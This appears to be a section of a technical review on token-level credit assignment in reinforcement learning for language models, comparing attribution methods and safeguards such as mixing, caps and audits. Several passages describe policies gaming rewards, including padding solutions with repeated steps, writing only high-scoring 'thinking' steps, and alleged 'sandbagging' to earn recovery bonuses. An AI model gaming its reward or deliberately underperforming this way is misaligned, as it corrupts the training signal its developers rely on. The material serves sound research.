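A credit error is random if its average is the same for every token the policy might write next, and systematic if the average differs between those tokens, so that one of them keeps getting too much credit. The error in the two-token example, where training favored the worse token, was systematic.

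*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in answer checkers, makes a similar distinction for the sequence score. A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if a feature of the response, such as a particular keyword, triggers it. A policy can learn to produce such a feature. Random errors, which the policy can't cause, only weaken the signal. If a checker randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the average reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1.

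*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested systematic checker errors in controlled experiments. Depending on the type of error, training took longer, stopped improving early or collapsed. The errors were in the score itself, not in how it was divided among tokens, so the results only make it plausible that systematic attribution errors are more dangerous than other attribution errors.

### When does uniform credit catch up?

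Attribution can reduce noise while adding a systematic error, or bias. *ARCA* describes token weighting in general as this kind of trade. Suppose that a single sample of a token's credit has variance 1 under uniform credit, and variance 0.25 with a bias of 0.1 under an attribution method. After $n$ samples, the expected squared errors are

$$\frac{1}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.25}{n}+0.1^2.$$

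They are equal when $0.75/n=0.01$, which gives $n=75$.

| Samples | Uniform credit | Attributed credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0350 |
| 75 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0108 |
| 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.0101 |

With fewer than 75 samples, attribution is more accurate despite its bias. With more, uniform credit is more accurate, and its advantage keeps growing because averaging doesn't remove the bias in attribution. Halving that bias to 0.05 would raise the threshold to 300 samples.

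It isn't obvious what counts as a sample in language-model training. A particular line of a proof may occur only once, so reducing noise matters more there than removing a small bias. But a batch of 64 responses with 50 full stops each contains 3,200 full stops. The policy uses the same parameters at all these positions, so an error that affects most full stops in the same way can add up within a single update. Attribution errors are therefore most likely to do harm when they favour common types of token.

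### RED's noise test

Li and colleagues tested how well RED tolerates errors by corrupting its token rewards on Nectar. They added noise to every token's reward except the last, and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last one, so that the total stayed the same:

$$\tilde r_t+\alpha\,\epsilon_t\ \ (t<T),\qquad \tilde r_T-\alpha\sum_{t<T}\epsilon_t.$$

The noise $\epsilon_t$ was normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the token rewards in that response. At $\alpha=1$, the noise is as large as the variation between tokens. In a response of 101 tokens, the correction at the last token then has a standard deviation ten times as large. PPO with these corrupted rewards still outperformed PPO with the whole score at the end.

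The test with added noise shows only that RED tolerates random errors. The noise averaged zero whatever token the policy wrote, so it left the expected update unchanged for any value of $\lambda$, PPO's weighting factor for later errors. The team takes the result as support for the broader claim that a redistribution needn't be optimal to be useful.

One could test the effect of a systematic error by adding 0.5 to the reward of every full stop and subtracting the total at the end of the response. With $\lambda=0.95$, a full stop 100 tokens from the end would get the full 0.5, but only about 0.6% of the matching deduction. Until the critic learned to expect the deduction, every such full stop would get nearly 0.5 too much credit, and a larger batch wouldn't reduce the error. Li and colleagues don't report a test like this.

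### What do ABC's failures add?

ABC also preserves the total reward, but it did worse than PPO or RLOO in all six comparisons that Li and colleagues ran. Systematic errors in its attention weights could explain this.

The losses don't prove that attention caused the failure. Li and colleagues say only that the failure "may be attributed" to it. ABC's same-sign rewards and its dependence on the reward model's zero point could cause problems even if the attention fell on the right tokens.

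Shuffling the attention weights within each response would help separate these explanations, because it would change only the positions and not the signs, sizes or total. If shuffled ABC matched PPO while normal ABC fell behind, the placement would be the cause. If both fell behind, the cause would probably be something else. The main ablations in the RED paper vary RED's own rewards and don't include this control.

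### How a policy could learn to attract credit

A systematic error can also change the data that the policy later learns from:

1. The attribution method gives some type of token more credit than it earned.
2. The update makes that token more likely.
3. The next batch contains more of these tokens, so the same error affects more updates.

The film review scored 2 whether it ended with a full stop or an exclamation mark, but ABC assigned 0.6 to the full stop and 1.2 to the exclamation mark. Suppose the policy starts by writing the exclamation mark 5% of the time, and each update follows the exact average gradient with a step size of 1. The probability of the exclamation mark reaches 10% after about 20 updates, 20% after about 11 more, and 95% after a little over 80 in total.

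The review scores 2 throughout, so a graph of the average score would show nothing unusual. In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and the score rises.

Several things can slow or stop the loop. The penalty for drifting from the reference model discourages large changes in style. If the favoured token lowers the score enough, the lost reward outweighs the extra credit. Methods that multiply GRPO advantages by token weights are also protected because those advantages average to zero within each group. If a favoured phrase is equally common in good and bad responses, the large positive credit it gets in some tends to offset the large negative credit it gets in others. But responses with a promising opening mostly have positive advantages, so the policy could still learn to use the phrase whenever a response is going well.

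The papers that introduced the methods above report no direct test of this loop. To test it, experimenters could multiply a harmless phrase's attribution by five and take the extra credit from the rest of the response. After training, they would compare how often the phrase appears with how often it appears under uniform credit. The loop is a well-founded prediction, but nobody has confirmed it for return decomposition.

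### MRTPO

Controls with deliberately wrong weights come closest to a direct test. One of the clearest is for MRTPO, a method for training with several rewards at once, introduced in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026).

A program that writes database queries in the language SQL might get one reward for the right format, another if the query runs, and a third if it returns the correct result. A variant of GRPO called GDPO computes a separate advantage for each reward, adds them up and gives every token the sum. MRTPO keeps the separate advantages but decides which tokens should get more of each:

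1. It writes out what each checker knows, such as the required format, the database's error message or a correct query.
2. It feeds the finished response back into the policy twice, once with all this information in the prompt and once without the information for one reward.
3. At every position, it measures how much the policy's next-token probabilities differ between the two readings. The result, $q_t$, runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.
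4. It multiplies that reward's advantage by the weight $w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,q_t/\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the average over the response.
5. It repeats this for each reward and adds up the results.

With $\beta=0.5$ and an average $q_t$ of 0.1, a token with $q_t=0.4$ gets a weight of 2.5, and a token with $q_t=0$ gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so each response keeps its total credit.

The method often finds the right part of the text. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed an instruction to end with a certain phrase, the phrase made up 4.4% of the tokens but accounted for 39.6% of the total difference. Across all satisfied instructions, the part that the checker reads made up 10.1% of the tokens and accounted for 27.6% of the difference.

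On SQL, a model of the same size averaged 71.55% accuracy over three runs with GDPO and 73.15% with MRTPO. Using one set of weights for the sum of all the rewards gave 72.56%. Shuffling MRTPO's weights within each response gave 71.03%, so the whole gain depended on which tokens received which weights. The final gains on other tasks were mostly about one point, but learning was sometimes much faster. After ten training steps on tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, compared with 2% with GDPO.

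Some of this success may come from the way MRTPO limits systematic errors. It compares the policy's predictions before each token is chosen, so $q_t$ doesn't depend on the choice. If the checkers' information is also the same for every response, as it is for instructions and tool calls, the weight doesn't favour any candidate token, apart from a small effect through $\bar q$. This protection is weaker for SQL, where the error message depends on the finished query.

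### Shuffled, random and reversed weights

The table compares uniform credit with deliberately wrong weights from several methods. Each figure is the change in percentage points. Where there are three figures, each is for a different model.

| Method and test | Wrong weights | Change from uniform credit |
|---|---|---|
| MRTPO, SQL | Shuffled | −0.5 |
| DATC, AlpacaEval | Shuffled | −4.8 |
| DATC, Arena-Hard | Shuffled | −1.5 |
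| OAR, mathematics | Random | −0.2, −0.5, 0.0 |
| Masking whole calculations, mathematics | Random | −0.9, +0.2, −0.1 |
| Masking whole calculations, mathematics | Reversed | −1.5, −0.3, −1.8 |

Most of the losses from shuffled and random weights are small. The exception is in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, where shuffled DATC weights scored below GRPO on all four measures.

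These controls are good evidence that the original weights contained useful information. But like RED's noise test, they provide little evidence about systematic errors, because shuffling adds noise without consistently favouring any token. A shuffled weight averages 1 at every position, whichever token is there, so the expected update is the same as with uniform credit.

Reversed weights come closer to a systematic error because they repeatedly emphasise the same wrong kinds of text. They did worse than uniform credit in the masking experiments, but they don't always do harm. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) tried a similar control, replacing each weight $w$, based on the model's confidence, with $2-w$. On logic puzzles, the reversed version did about as well as GRPO, and the normal version did better than both.

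Li and colleagues also checked OAR's weights more directly. They took 500 solutions, replaced a token in each with the policy's second choice, let the policy finish the solution, and recorded whether the answer changed between right and wrong. OAR ranked the decisive tokens higher than entropy did. This test uses the policy's own alternatives, but it measures only which positions matter, so a method could pass it and still favour the wrong token at each of those positions.

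Methods differ in which tokens they weight more heavily. OAR gives more weight to tokens that affect the model's answer more, while CSCR, the method in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, gives less weight to tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity. Unless the two scores measure quite different things, the methods can't both be giving more credit to the tokens that contributed most to the reward.

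### When policies exploit dense rewards

Process reward models provide more direct evidence of exploitation. If training adds up their step rewards, a longer solution can earn more just by having more steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a policy can get a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. If a good step earns 0.5, repeating it ten times adds 5 to the return, while a correct answer usually earns only 1.

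That paper proposes two remedies. One caps the step rewards so that most steps get zero and only bad ones get a penalty. The other rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. These differences telescope, as RED's do, so the return from any step onwards includes that step's score once and no later scores. Repetition then adds no reward, though a single overrated step can still get too much credit.

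*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a more extreme case. With summed rewards, the model learned to write only "thinking" steps, which scored highly, and never solved the problem. The paper's remedy replaces the sum with the minimum:

$$G_t=\min(r_t,\dots,r_n).$$

Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.9 and their minimum is −0.5. Ten more thinking steps worth 0.9 each would raise the sum to 10.9 but leave the minimum unchanged. Extra steps can lower the minimum but never raise it, so training on the minimum doesn't reward padding and somewhat favors solutions with fewer steps.

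*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) says that language models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. The paper gives this as the reason its reward subtracts 0.3 when the model loops without reaching the exact answer, but it does not present the farming as a measured result.

*Cliff* (2026) works out when partial credit can give a wrong solution more total credit than a correct one. Each token before the first mistake gets $\lambda A - b$, where $A$ is the advantage of a correct response, $b$ is a baseline, and $\lambda$ is a fraction unrelated to PPO's $\lambda$. Suppose $A=1$, $b=0.05$, a correct solution has 300 tokens, and a wrong one has 1,000 tokens before its first mistake. The correct solution's total credit is $300 \times 0.95 = 285$. The wrong one gets 450 with $\lambda=0.5$, but only 250 with $\lambda=0.3$. To keep wrong responses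 from gaining credit by getting longer, $\lambda$ would have to be at most 0.05 here, and the main experiments set it to zero. The paper notes that a longer correct stretch of reasoning isn't necessarily padding and may deserve the credit.

Some claims of exploitation are more convincing than others. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SHAPE* that an earlier method, MRT, rewards "sandbagging", where a model gets itself into trouble to earn credit for recovering. MRT's bonus for a segment is proportional to $R-\Phi(s_k)$, where $\Phi(s_k)$ is the estimated chance of success at the start of the segment. In a successful solution, a segment that starts at 0.1 therefore earns more than one that starts at 0.5.

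The evidence for sandbagging is indirect. During training, the share of segments that lowered the chance of success had late spikes under MRT and declined steadily under SHAPE, but such spikes could have other causes. The theory is also doubtful, because the model has already reached $s_k$ when it writes the segment, so $\Phi(s_k)$ is only a baseline. An earlier segment that lowered the chance of success doesn't receive the later bonus unless training adds the bonuses together.

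In the clear cases of exploitation, writing more text increases the total reward. A redistribution that preserves the sequence score removes this incentive, because extra tokens only divide the same score into more parts. The evidence from process rewards shows that policies can find weaknesses in dense rewards, but not how readily they would exploit a wrong division of a fixed total.

### Mixing, floors and caps

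The simplest safeguard is to mix the attributed reward with the original one. This reduces a systematic error in proportion to the original reward's share of the mixture, but doesn't remove it. A floor of uniform credit does the same for errors in token weights. MRTPO gives every token a weight of at least $1-\beta$, and P2T keeps the full step reward as the base for every token.

Whether a given mixture is enough depends on the size of the error. In the two-token example, the better token *d* should lead *c* by 0.2 after *a*. Rescaled to average 1 over the response, the misleading weights are 1.8 for *c* and 0.2 for *d*. MRTPO's setting of $\beta=0.5$ would bring them to 1.4 and 0.6. The credits would then be 0.56 for *c* and 0.36 for *d*, so training would still prefer the wrong token. It would prefer *d* only if $\beta$ were below 0.25.

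Nobody knows this threshold in advance, and tuning for a high reward can remove the safeguard. In Li and colleagues' experiments with RED on Nectar, the average reward tended to rise with the share of redistributed reward and was highest with no mixing. Zhai and colleagues found that the best $\beta$ depended on the task. On SQL, in single runs, accuracy was 73.59% at $\beta = 0.25$, 73.36% at 0.5 and 72.82% at 0.75. On instruction following, $\beta = 0.5$ did best.

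Caps prevent a few tokens from dominating an update. DATC smooths its weights for each response just enough to keep the largest one below a fixed limit. MRTPO splits the token advantages into a uniform part and a reallocated part, and shrinks the reallocated part if its mean square over the batch is larger than that of the uniform part. This formula limits only the batch average, so an individual token can still exceed the limit, although Zhai and colleagues describe it as a limit on each token. Neither kind of cap would remove a small, consistent preference such as the 0.1 bias in the 75-sample calculation.

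### Preserving the total

Rescaling the weights to a fixed total, as OAR does, keeps the updates comparable in size. But a method can still concentrate that total on very few tokens.

*ARCA*, from June 2026, measures this concentration in models trained with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on called an adapter. ARCA scores each token by how far the adapter moves the network's final internal representation at that position. It adds a tiny constant to every score to prevent division by zero, then rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.

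The experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 100 steps. The second column shows how widely each method spread its credit. A value of 5% means the credit was as concentrated as if 25 tokens in a 500-token response had shared it equally. The last column gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

| Basis of the weights | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy, single answer | At least one of four correct |
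|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| Improbable tokens | 5.2% | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Drops in uncertainty | 7.3% | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Change from the reference model | 5.5% | 56.5 | 67.0 |
| ARCA | 33.4% | 59.0 | 68.0 |

Uniform credit gave the best single-answer accuracy, so any noise reduction from the other weightings didn't outweigh their drawbacks on this measure. But each row is a single run tested on 200 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Only the 10-point loss from emphasising improbable tokens is large compared with that error, and even that could be partly chance. All the weightings had the same total, so preserving the total didn't prevent credit from becoming extremely concentrated.

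ARCA could also have a feedback loop, because it gives the largest weights to positions where training has already changed the model most, and those positions then get the largest updates. The paper treats the weights as fixed during each update, so the network gets no direct reward for increasing them, but they could still grow at the same positions over many updates. The published concentration figures are averages over training, so they don't show whether this happened.

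### Gradual starts and audits

MRTPO also phases in its weights by raising $\beta$ from zero to its full value over the first ten steps. Wu and colleagues recommend a similar schedule for P2T when the process reward model is unreliable. A gradual start can protect the policy while early updates are unstable, but training runs for 100 steps on SQL and 300 on instruction following, so any systematic error has its full effect for most of the run. Zhai and colleagues' ablations don't test training without the cap or the gradual start, so we don't know how much either contributes.

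The 75-sample calculation suggests the opposite schedule. Attribution helps most when there are few samples and noise is the main problem, so training could rely on it early and then return to uniform credit. Neither paper reports a test of this schedule.

All these safeguards limit the damage from an error but do not detect it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related limit for answer checkers, showing that the information observed in training is generally not enough to tell which accepted answers are wrong, or to guarantee fewer such errors without losing correct answers. The paper proposes auditing some responses for real correctness and using the results to correct the update. In its experiments, partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct responses.

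When a redistribution preserves the total reward, the sequence score alone can't show that credit went to the wrong token. Finding such errors requires other information, which could come from sampling continuations at a small number of positions and using them to check the credit assigned there.
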